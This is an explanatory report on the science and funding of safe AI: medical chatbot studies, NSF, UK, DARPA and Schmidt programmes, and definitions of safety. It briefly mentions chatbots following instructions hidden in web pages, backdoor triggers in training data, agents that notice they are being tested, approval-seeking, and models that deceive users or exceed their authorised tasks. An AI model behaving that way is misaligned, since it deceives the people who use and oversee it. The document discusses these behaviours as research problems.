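# Safe and trustworthy AI as a scientific research problem: accuracy, transparency and safety guarantees

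## The research problem: accurate models without safety guarantees

Machine learning builds software from examples rather than from hand-written rules. The resulting models are often highly accurate, meaning that they give the correct output on a large share of cases like those on which their developers tested them. But the developers can usually say little about how a model will behave in other cases, or about how it arrived at a particular output. Research on safe and trustworthy AI addresses this weakness. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation (NSF) workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, poses the scientific question of how to build AI systems that are safe and trustworthy as well as accurate and performant.

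Engineers call a system "performant" when it is fast and capable enough to be useful. A system is safe, roughly, when the risk of harm from using it stays below a level that people judge tolerable. "Trustworthy" is a broader term for systems that deserve to be relied on. Designers of learning algorithms have traditionally put accuracy first. The workshop's participants wanted safety to be an equally important design goal, but they admitted that what "safety" means is much clearer for some systems than for others.

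Two systems show the difference. One is a camera component that recognises pedestrians so that a car can brake for them, and the other is a chatbot that people ask for medical advice. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year.

### How engineers train a neural network

Both systems rely on neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters or weights. A network consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. In the camera component, the first layer receives the brightness values of the pixels, and the last layer might give a score between 0 and 1 for "pedestrian". The weights start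 out random, so at first the scores don't indicate whether a pedestrian is present.

Training needs examples with known answers. People collect images and attach a label to each, such as "pedestrian", and a loss function then turns every error into a number. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct label. If a pedestrian really is in the picture, a score of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a score of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Training tries to make the average cost over all n examples small:

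L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, xᵢ for an image, yᵢ for its label, f(xᵢ; θ) for the network's output and ℓ for the loss on that example. The training program computes the gradient ∇L(θ), which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the size of the step. In practice, the program uses a small random batch of examples for each step and repeats the step many times, and no engineer picks the final value of any weight.

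A network can reach a low loss by fitting accidental details of its training images, which is called overfitting. Engineers therefore keep some of the data back as a test set and measure accuracy on that. If the network labels 9,700 of 10,000 test images correctly, they may expect about 97% accuracy on further images, but only if those images come from the same source and are collected in the same way. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) points out that training rarely reaches zero loss, and that even zero loss on the training data would guarantee nothing about performance on the images a car encounters later. Statisticians can prove bounds on the loss for new data, but those bounds depend on assumptions that don't hold in practice.

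### Written software and learned software

Engineers of conventional safety-critical software start with a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. They break it down into requirements for each part, write the code and check each part against its requirements. A reviewer can go through the code line by line. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, presupposes this way of working.

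Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, assessed which of the standard's 75 software techniques still apply when a component is learned. Tests that treat the component as a closed box, such as trying boundary values, apply without change. A code walk-through does not apply directly, because a reviewer cannot follow a table of weights as they would code. A rule against using one variable name for several purposes is meaningless for a network.

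The specification caused more trouble than the code. "Identify pedestrians" is a reasonable high-level requirement, and engineers can trace it to the hazard of hitting someone. But no list of necessary and sufficient conditions covers a child in a carnival costume, a man carrying a ladder and a figure half hidden behind a van. Partial rules are possible. For instance, a rule that pedestrians must be less than nine feet tall lets engineers discard some false detections. Beyond such rules, people grasp these categories partly through examples, and Salay and colleagues suggest that functions of this kind may require machine learning. If they are right, engineers use a learned component because they can't write a complete specification, and more diligence would not have produced one.

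The training examples then serve as a substitute for the specification, and engineers disagree about how adequate they are. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) treats the lack of a design specification as unavoidable in high-performance models and counts the training data as a large, indirect part of one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly traces most if not all of a learned component's low-level functional requirements to its training data and learning parameters. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), however, flatly denies that a training set is an adequate substitute. Even a representative set may contain too few dangerous cases, since these tend to be rare, and conditions on the road may come to differ from those in the data.

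The two positions are closer than they seem. Examples do shape the component's behaviour, as a specification is meant to. But they are finite, so an engineer can't use them to look up what the component should do in a scene unlike any of them. As Salay and colleagues observe, training fits the model to the examples by construction, so the model's agreement with them verifies very little.

One remedy is to write requirements for the data. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) does this for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system, and links the data requirements to the safety requirements they serve. Any image with pedestrians must contain exactly one. Images from heavy snowfall are excluded because such weather is outside SMIRK's operational domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work. A reviewer can at least see the limits of the data from these rules. Practice elsewhere seems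 less orderly. Practitioners interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) described data requirements as unclear and disconnected from data selection, and six of them attributed this to missing requirements on variety and missing criteria for completeness.

### Foundation models

The pedestrian component performs one task, whereas the medical chatbot usually runs on a foundation model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) introduced this term for any model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A large language model is the best-known kind. Its first stage of training needs no human labels because the next word in the text serves as the label. The network receives the beginning of a passage, and the loss measures how badly it predicted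 that word. Developers then refine the model, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer, and build it into a product with a chat interface, filters and web access.

Large models are hard to review. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, far too many for a person to read, and a single parameter means nothing by itself. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion. According to Bommasani and colleagues, a new ability emerged with this increase that nobody had trained for or anticipated. Users could give GPT-3 a new task by describing it in a prompt. When abilities can appear in this way, reviewers do not have a complete list of what to review.

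The range of use is harder to specify for a general model than for a narrow one. SMIRK's developers could rule out snow, but a general chatbot may be asked about anything from chest pain to a tax return. Its range of use is bounded only by what its training and test data imply, which the National Academies regard as hard to characterise for safety purposes. Outsiders often cannot consult those data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes public information about training data as limited and inconsistent. A firm that builds a medical assistant on another company's model therefore inherits any flaws in that model and may have no way to look for them beforehand.

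### What is missing

Compared with conventional software, we have no reason to expect an accurate model to behave well outside the test set, no readable explanation of how it works, and no precise definition of what would count as safe.

The camera component can cause deaths when it encounters situations outside the test set. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Arizona struck a person who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. According to the National Academies, the perception software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", and the car started braking late. Adding more images helps only to a degree, because engineers have no good measure of whether a set of images covers the world. Comparing images pixel by pixel doesn't provide one, since almost every image is far from every other by that measure.

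A medical chatbot that does well on test cases can do much worse when patients type the questions themselves. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten written scenarios to three language models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. They then had 1,298 people in the UK work through the same scenarios, most of them with help from one of the models. Those with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, who mostly used internet search or their own knowledge. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with a message that left out needed information. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may get more information from hesitant users. Developers should worry for longer about the finding that, in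 several cases, models scored above 80% on matching medical exam questions but below 20% with real users.

The same experiment shows why it matters that people can understand how a system works. Two participants sent nearly identical messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. If a programmer had written the rules, an engineer could have traced both messages to the line where their paths split and fixed it. In a network, both messages pass through the same billions of multiplications, so the developers have no such line to find. Engineers also cannot inspect a pedestrian-recognition network to learn which kinds of pedestrian it will miss. They have to discover them in tests or on the road.

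Safety is easier to define precisely for the car, which must not hit people, than for medical advice, where the right answer depends on what the patient has disclosed so far. Everyone can agree afterwards whether the car hit someone. Hua and colleagues give the example of a patient who writes, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" They think the model should ask for the missing details and briefly mention immediate precautions. If the patient then reports weakness on one side of the body, the right advice is to seek emergency care. If the patient had skipped a meal and the dizziness has passed, a little self-care may be enough. They built 500 cases like this and tested 11 models on a held-out portion. Only 33.5% of answers asked for more information when they should have, even when the models were instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented. That figure depends on the researchers' own labels,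 and another panel might have labelled some cases differently. They drafted the labels with GPT-5.5, and a doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee checked the doubtful ones.

A dispute over ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, shows how much depends on where such lines are drawn. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the case required. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure in consumer health AI* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the four cases behind that figure and found 17% under-triage with the original exam-style format and 50% with free-text answers. But every free-text answer counted as a failure had recommended same-day care, one step less urgent than the answer scored as correct. More tests will not settle whether that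 advice is dangerous or acceptable, because that depends on the specification.

Making chatbots more cautious doesn't solve the problem either. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Nour and Weilnhammer (2026) found that the chatbots under-triaged only 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%). But of the 786 wrong answers across all levels of urgency, 763 recommended more urgent care than the case called for. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never under-triage, but it would fill emergency departments with people who should have stayed at home. Before engineers can test whether a chatbot is safe, let alone prove it, someone has to decide how many needless visits are acceptable to avoid one missed emergency.

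Models have become far more capable since 2023. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and the leading models of late 2026 are stronger still. But the workshop's question is still open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood and that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be after release.

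## How funders turned safe AI into research programmes

Other funders supported research on parts of safe AI before NSF funded it as a subject of its own. From 2017, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the Explainable AI programme to develop models that could explain their decisions to users while staying accurate. Its Assured Autonomy programme, which dates from about the same time, sought ways to check the safety of vehicles and other machines with components that use machine learning, both before and during operation.

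Meanwhile, researchers were listing problems to work on. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, called for work on verification (did we build the system right?), validity (did we build the right system?), security against attackers, and human control once a system is running. A year later Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, concentrated on accidents, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its reward covers only the cleaning. Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, started from formal methods, which engineers use to prove mathematically that hardware or software meets a specification, and explained why these methods are hard to apply to learned components. Of the three agendas, this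 last one was the closest to NSF's first programme.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023 NSF invited proposals for its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. A learning-enabled system has at least one component whose behaviour comes from training, such as a car's pedestrian-detection camera. According to the call, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the agency planned to spend $20 million over two years in partnership with two linked charities, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. The charities could observe the review process and read anonymised reviews, but NSF made the decisions. It also barred the charities' employees from joining proposals or writing letters of support.

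NSF started from the weakness of fixed test sets. It conceded that verifying a system for every possible input may be "difficult, if not impossible". It proposed instead that researchers systematically generate test conditions from a realistic but somewhat pessimistic picture of the operating environment, and establish the safety claim for those conditions. For the pedestrian camera, a simulator might produce far more dusk, rain and half-hidden people than a normal month of driving would. The resulting claim covers more than a test score does, but it is only as reliable as the simulator. NSF therefore also wanted better ways to monitor systems in use, to catch hazards that nobody had foreseen.

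The agency required every applicant to state a safety claim and a way to check it. A team working on automatic braking, for instance, would have to identify the learned component, here the network that detects pedestrians, and explain why it suits the system. It would also have to state in plain English what safety means for the system "end to end", for example that the car stops before it reaches anyone in its lane. A claim that the camera is 97% accurate would not be enough, because it covers only one part and doesn't establish that the car brakes in time. The team would have to explain why the safety property is critical and list the assumptions about the environment under which it holds, such as a dry road and a speed below 50 km/h. Finally, it would need a technique, at least partly automated, for establishing how far the property holds, and a plan to validate that technique in simulation,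 in prototypes and on an actual system, scaled down if necessary.

NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked any of the required sections. Teams could ask for up to $800,000, or up to $1.5 million if they planned experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. A "safety guarantee" in this programme could rest on mathematical or empirical evidence, so it need not be a proof, but it had to come with error bounds or rigorous experiments and a precise statement of what the system guarantees. NSF would count the programme a success if developers could one day explain informally why a system is safe to deploy in an unpredictable environment and back up the explanation with rigorous evidence.

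NSF excluded projects that would increase safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard measures such as accuracy. Without this rule, almost any work on machine learning could have qualified, since a car whose camera makes fewer mistakes will presumably hit fewer people. A team that raised the camera's accuracy from 97% to 98% might well save lives, but it still couldn't say when the car is safe.

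NSF also ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries. It gave no reason, but it already had a separate cybersecurity programme. The exclusion makes the scientific problem easier because attackers, unlike rain or darkness, adapt to an engineer's defences and look for inputs the engineer overlooked. But a pedestrian is in the same danger whether a car's camera fails because of glare or tampering, so a guarantee that assumes there are no attackers leaves out part of what the public would mean by safety.

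In the first year NSF spent $10.9 million on 11 projects, slightly more than the nine awards and $10 million it had planned. Most concerned robots, vehicles, power grids or machines that learn by trial and error. A Princeton team set out to build a supervisor that monitors a robot or self-driving car and intervenes when necessary. In the University of Virginia's project, CRASH, engineers use a program to search for rare but realistic traffic scenarios in which driving software fails, then improve the software so that the failure doesn't recur. Researchers at Wisconsin worked on detecting data unlike those a model was trained on. Only two projects were clearly about systems that generate text or other content. One, at Harvard, sought mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended.

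### The workshop of February 2025

Alur's workshop, on 26 February 2025, began as a meeting for these grantees to discuss their results. According to *Science of Safe AI*, most of them came from control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical machinery. The organisers also invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models. The participants concluded that AI safety needs four research communities.

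The medical chatbot shows how they divided the work. Researchers in human-AI interaction would find out what assurances patients and doctors need before they can reasonably trust it. Learning theorists would design training algorithms that make such assurances possible, and specialists in foundation models would build these into a language model and defend it against attacks. Formal-methods researchers would then develop tools to check whether the chatbot meets the requirements.

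The scheme depends on the first group giving the others a requirement they can analyse, and the dispute over ChatGPT Health shows how hard that can be. The participants knew this and asked for new specification languages that could combine absolute rules with statistical ones, and perhaps even capture whether people perceive a system as safe. No such language currently exists for medical advice.

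One of the workshop's four working groups covered attacks, which NSF had excluded two years earlier. Language models make it hard to separate attacks from ordinary use, because a chatbot with web access may read a page on which someone has hidden an instruction, and may follow it. The group also worried about people tampering with training data, for example to make a robot misbehave when it receives a secret signal. It considered this threat underexplored for robots and for models that operate other software.

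### Later programmes

Several initiatives with different purposes have since taken up safe AI. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. Schmidt Sciences, an American charity, set out its priorities for 2026 in *The Science of Trustworthy AI*. DARPA and NSF followed in June 2026 with AI Forge, which serves national security. Scientists who met in Singapore wrote a shared list of priorities, the Singapore Consensus, in 2025 and revised it in 2026.

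| Programme | What it means by safety | Evidence it wants | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (2023) | The whole system avoids harmful behaviour under stated conditions, attackers aside | Proof or rigorous experiment, validated on simulated or actual systems | NSF with two charities; $20 million planned |
| Alignment Project (2025) | AI systems do not attempt actions that threaten collective security, or cannot carry them out | No single standard; projects range from mathematics to cognitive science | Governments, companies and charities; over £27 million |
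| Science of Trustworthy AI (2026) | Behaviour matches what people intended, including under new conditions and pressure | Tests that measure the right property and predict behaviour in use | Schmidt Sciences |
| AI Forge (2026) | Operators can understand, predict and control the system, and it withstands attack | Auditable evidence that officials can use to certify a system | A forum of government, companies and universities |
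| Singapore Consensus (2025, revised 2026) | AI is trustworthy, reliable and secure | Risk assessment, specification, validation and verification | None; it is a list of priorities |

The definitions differ enough that a good project for one funder could be irrelevant to another. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the institute accepts projects that address either of two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even if they attempt to, and how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. NSF's programme also had room for work on failures such as a camera overlooking a pedestrian or a chatbot misjudging a headache. These failures could hurt people, but they fall outside AISI's questions because neither system is attempting a dangerous action. The two funders' interests overlap somewhat, because NSF also counted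 "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the behaviours that developers must prevent.

Schmidt Sciences also centres its agenda on misalignment, but defines it by behaviour. It takes a system's goal to be whatever the system reliably steers towards across contexts, regardless of what goes on inside it. The first of the agenda's three aims is to explain why models that do well in training can still learn goals that fail under new conditions, and to forecast such failures. Developers may have rewarded the wrong thing, or the training may have been consistent with several goals. For instance, a chatbot trained on people's ratings could learn to be helpful or merely to win approval, and both would earn high ratings as long as users can tell good advice from bad.

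For its second aim, measurement and remedies, Schmidt Sciences wants tests that measure what they claim to measure (construct validity) and whose results predict behaviour in real use (predictive validity). The medical exam questions in Bean and colleagues' experiment lacked predictive validity, since high scores did not predict how well the models would help members of the public with written scenarios. The agenda also calls for tests that stay informative when developers train their models to pass them, and for remedies that change what a model has learned rather than just its output. The third aim is oversight of systems whose work people can no longer check directly, and of groups of interacting systems, which may cause harm together even if each is harmless alone.

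The agenda likens today's AI development to alchemy. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* adds that many demonstrations of unsafe behaviour are isolated and that remedies often don't work on other models. Schmidt Sciences wants clear standards for when test results justify real-world decisions. It suggests that researchers ask, among other questions, what would falsify the claim that a test is reliable enough for deployment decisions.

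UK AISI does not require one particular kind of evidence. Two of its advisers, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, stress provable guarantees in their statements for the institute, but its grants cover much more than proofs. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the funded projects. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can follow. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model will result. Only this last project comes close to NSF's idea of a guarantee, and it has yet to be shown that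 a predictable training process would lead to a safe model.

The state is both a funder and the eventual user in DARPA's *AI Forge*, which lists 15 research challenges, five each on AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. The robustness challenges deal with attackers, whom NSF left out in 2023. All 15 grew out of a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. DARPA wants evidence that an official can use when deciding whether to authorise a system. It doubts that current benchmarks provide it, partly because capable AI agents may notice that they are being tested.

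DARPA's challenges also repeatedly require that safeguards not degrade the mission, which can conflict with safety as a civilian would understand it. One challenge concerns systems that keep learning during operations, which gives an enemy a chance to corrupt them through the data they receive. DARPA holds that the benefits of such learning outweigh the risks and asks researchers to secure it, whereas a cautious engineer might switch it off. This military judgement may be right for a drone whose opponents change tactics every week, but a hospital could reasonably make the opposite one.

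AI Forge is also the least advanced of the programmes. NSF announced that a nonprofit would run the forum, which would launch in the summer of 2026. DARPA has since reported nearly 130 responses to its request for information from universities, which shows interest but not yet results.

The Alignment Project has got further, though its future is uncertain. It began with just over £15 million and grew to £27 million in February 2026, when OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined. Other contributors include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian and Australian governments, and ARIA, a British research agency with its own Safeguarded AI programme. Researchers anywhere in the world could apply, whereas NSF had restricted its money to US institutions. AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft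 join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round for summer 2026. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, without giving a reason. The institute still expects to run other academic grants.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) shows how much the researchers behind such programmes agree on, though it awards no grants itself. More than 100 participants from 11 countries contributed to it, and it draws on the International AI Safety Report and on the agendas of companies, governments and academics. Its authors tried to include everyone's terminology and topics, which helps a document win broad support but makes it less useful to a funder who has to reject most proposals.

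Singapore AISI published the revision, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, in July 2026. Its abstract describes a new focus on society's resilience and on increasingly autonomous AI agents. Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* states that misuse and incidents had grown over the previous year, and that a companion report now covers the risks of agents. The chapter on building systems keeps the order of conventional software engineering: specify and validate the purpose, design the system, then verify that it meets the specification.

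The 2026 list of contributors includes several researchers from the Shanghai AI Lab and a member of the EU's AI Office. Both the EU and China had funded related work before 2023 under other names. The EU's TAILOR network, which started in 2020, treats safety as one element of trustworthy AI, alongside others such as fairness and privacy. In 2021 China's National Natural Science Foundation opened a major research plan on explainable and generalisable AI methods. Neither was organised around a safety guarantee, unlike NSF's 2023 programme.

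### The argument for public money

AI companies have a great deal of money and an obvious interest in products that work, so the funders need a reason to pay for this research themselves. *Science of Safe AI* gives a short one. Because it is hard to make money from safety, the industry gives it lower priority, and academic researchers should therefore take it up with government funding. (Many of the workshop's participants lived partly on such funding, so they were hardly neutral.)

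Schmidt Sciences accepts that the leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models. But it argues that their incentive to do foundational work is often weaker than their incentive to improve products, especially when the benefits are spread widely or lie far in the future. It calls such advances a "global public good". Economists use the term for things that people can use without using them up and that are hard to withhold from those who haven't paid. If one company found and published a reliable way to prove that a network will not miss pedestrians, its competitors could use the method too. The company would bear the whole cost but receive only part of the benefit, so it would probably spend less on such research than would be worthwhile for society.

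DARPA instead argues that national security problems remain underfunded because they have no immediate commercial payoff. But the beneficiary here is a large customer that could pay for what it needs. The case for AI Forge is therefore closer to the ordinary case for military research, and it provides little evidence about whether the civilian market undersupplies safety.

AI companies do invest in safety. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which accompanied a $7.5 million (£5.6 million) gift to the Alignment Project, states that the company invests heavily in its own safety research. Some industry funding for outside researchers comes in smaller amounts. The AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 per grant in credits for its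 own training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). These sums don't show what the companies spend internally, which is the most important figure for judging how much they neglect safety.

Suppose a company went further and shelved a finished model because it had failed the company's own safety tests, say by deceiving users or by going beyond the tasks they had authorised. That would count against the crude form of the argument, in which safety has no commercial value. But customers notice these defects too, and few firms would pay for an agent that deceives them about its work, so the company would have a business reason as well as an ethical one to hold the model back. It could also test the model conscientiously and shelve it without producing the kind of knowledge that Schmidt Sciences wants to pay for, such as a general account of why models learn the wrong goals or proof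 that a test predicts behaviour in use.

The stronger argument for outside money may therefore be the variety of research it supports rather than the total amount. Resolution is a nonprofit founded in 2026 by researchers from Timaeus, another nonprofit, and members of the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project. It argues that safety research in AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. Its founders want theoretical reasons to expect that AI systems that behave well in tests will also behave well in situations nobody can test. They admit that all their own approaches could fail. They were raising money when they criticised the companies' research, but OpenAI partly agrees with them. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research there, welcomed the Alignment Project because independent teams can test "different assumptions and approaches".

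If companies underinvest in safety, governments could use liability or regulation to make unsafe products more expensive for those who sell them, instead of funding the research themselves. A car maker would then have a reason to test its cameras more thoroughly, but little reason to share what it learned. Grants are better suited to producing shared knowledge, and charities can give them too.

Philanthropic funders now support this work on a much larger scale than the public programmes do. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the charity, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. These totals cover much more than the science of safe systems. An analysis in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million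 AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight projects at about $12 million. But one recent grant has a similar purpose to the Alignment Project and is far larger. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a base of $108 million, with the rest conditional on hiring and computing needs. The full $160 million is eight times what NSF planned to spend in two years, and the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

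Coefficient Giving reports that its main constraint is now staff time, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, another government fund that competes for the same senior researchers would add little. Universities, however, train new researchers. Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and it concedes that its focus on experienced researchers may reduce opportunities for beginners. NSF's programme, by contrast, paid for university projects and encouraged the students and postdoctoral researchers working on them to attend its annual meetings.

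Public money may also be more independent of the companies, though this depends on how governments organise it. Resolution expects much of the next wave of philanthropy to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who grow rich when Anthropic goes public. Research that finds fault with those companies' models would then rely on wealth derived from the same models. But public programmes also involve the companies. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic contribute to the Alignment Project, and DARPA tells AI companies that AI Forge will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future systems. NSF kept its donors further away, letting the two charities observe the reviews but giving them no say in the awards.

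## What "safe" and "trustworthy" mean

Funders of safe AI disagree about which harms matter, but engineers of cars, aircraft and power plants already shared a vocabulary when these programmes began. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write technical standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. The National Academies adapted these definitions for their 2025 report on machine learning.

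### Risk and the threshold

Some engineers turn risk into a single number. RVS's *Definitions*, a glossary of safety engineering, defines it as the expected severity of harm:

R = Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of harmful event i, say in a year of use, and sᵢ is its severity in some agreed unit, such as deaths. By this formula, a machine that kills one person every ten years on average and a plant that kills 100 people once in a thousand years carry the same risk, 0.1 deaths a year. Many people would still find the plant more worrying. The National Academies ask only that risk depend on both frequency and severity, so a regulator can give disasters extra weight.

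No system has zero risk. In 2022 the fatality risk of commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who took one flight a day would on average fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. People call flying safe because they tolerate that risk. The National Academies therefore consider it a misconception that a system is simply safe or unsafe. But the IEC, the standards body for electrical technology, does classify energy storage systems as being in a "safe state" or an "unsafe state", depending on whether conditions could arise that lead to intolerable risk. The two views are compatible because risk varies by degrees, and a threshold for tolerable risk separates safe from unsafe. A system's classification can therefore change when the threshold changes, even if the system stays the same.

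Engineers can estimate a risk, but they cannot calculate how much of it people should accept. The National Academies want engineers, companies, regulators and the public to decide that together, and expect the acceptable level to vary with the setting. For example, the threshold for an aircraft may be different in war than in commercial service. A 1980s scale from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, reproduced in Billarand (2022), includes a band of risk that is tolerable for workers but unacceptable for the public except in exceptional circumstances. A threshold can be too strict as well as too lax. The Wright brothers accepted dangers that no airline passenger would accept today, and they might never have flown if society had held them to the modern threshold.

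ISO/IEC also want standards writers to review the threshold as technology improves. A pedestrian camera that is good enough now may not be once a better one costs the same. They also expect suppliers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes anything users predictably do. The makers of a medical chatbot therefore can't blame patients for leaving out an important symptom, since studies have shown that many will.

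### Safe states, attackers and people

Participants in the NSF workshop proposed several definitions of safety but did not settle on one. *Science of Safe AI* groups these definitions into safety with respect to the system's states, to adversaries and to people.

A state describes a system at one moment, for example by a drone's height and speed. Safety with respect to states means that the system never enters a forbidden one. The workshop's example is a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that must not hit the ceiling. Let h be its height in metres and v its upward speed in metres per second, and suppose that it has room to rise to 3 metres. The set of safe states is then

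S = {(h, v) : h ≤ 3}

and the requirement is that (h, v) stay in S at all times. It isn't enough for the controller to check the height. A drone at 2.9 metres that is rising at 2 metres per second is still in S, but if it can slow its climb by at most a = 5 metres per second squared, it will rise another v²/2a = 0.4 metres before it stops. Engineers therefore look for a smaller set in which the drone can always remain:

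C = {(h, v) : h ≤ 3 and, if v > 0, h + v²/2a ≤ 3}

At 2 metres per second, the drone must start braking at 2.6 metres or lower. While it brakes at full strength, h grows as fast as v²/2a shrinks, so their sum stays constant and the drone stays in C. Control engineers call a set forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. The proof assumes normal conditions, so a strong updraught could still push the drone into the ceiling.

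*AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 to help organisations manage AI risks, also defines safety by states. Under defined conditions, a safe system must not lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. Such definitions suit mathematical proof because they contain no probabilities or severities, but this also means that a light tap on the ceiling violates the requirement as much as a crash does. Someone must first think about risk to decide which states to forbid. That is easy for a ceiling, but the workshop's participants also proposed the definition "bad things do not happen", and nobody could write down the set of states it describes.

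A system is safe against adversaries if it withstands attempts to make it fail. Researchers usually state an attack model, which specifies what the attacker can do. For example, the model might allow an attacker to alter every pixel of a camera image slightly but not to put a sticker on the lens. Any claim of safety then covers only slight pixel changes.

Safety with respect to people addresses the concern that a system can pass both of these tests and still seem unsafe to those who have to live or work with it. The participants wanted a safe system to be able to communicate its expected behaviour, reasoning and limitations. This combines how much harm people face with how well they understand the system, which the engineers' definitions treat separately. For example, a patient could understand a chatbot's limits very well and still be harmed because no doctor was available.

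### Reliable, robust, secure or aligned, but unsafe

Several properties resemble safety, but a system can have any of them without being safe. One is reliability, which NIST, following an international specification, defines as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. If the requirements for an automatic brake mention only pedestrians, the brake may meet them for years and still let the car hit a cyclist. A system can also be unreliable without causing harm, such as a car that won't start in the garage.

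A robust system maintains its level of performance in a variety of circumstances. A detector that misses 3% of pedestrians in sunshine, rain and darkness alike is robust in this sense, but a car that relied on it alone would be dangerous. NIST adds that a robust system should minimise harm in unexpected settings, so its definition of robustness includes part of safety.

Security protects a system against unauthorised access and use. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, a chatbot missed the signs of a brain haemorrhage although no attacker had tampered with it.

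The UK's Alignment Project uses "alignment" to mean that an AI system acts as people intend. Whether a system is aligned then depends on whose intentions count, since a chatbot that gives a poisoner accurate instructions does what its user intends. A system can also cause harm when everyone involved means well. A care robot may try to lift a patient out of bed, as its designers intended, and drop her because its grip is too weak.

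### Lists of trustworthy properties

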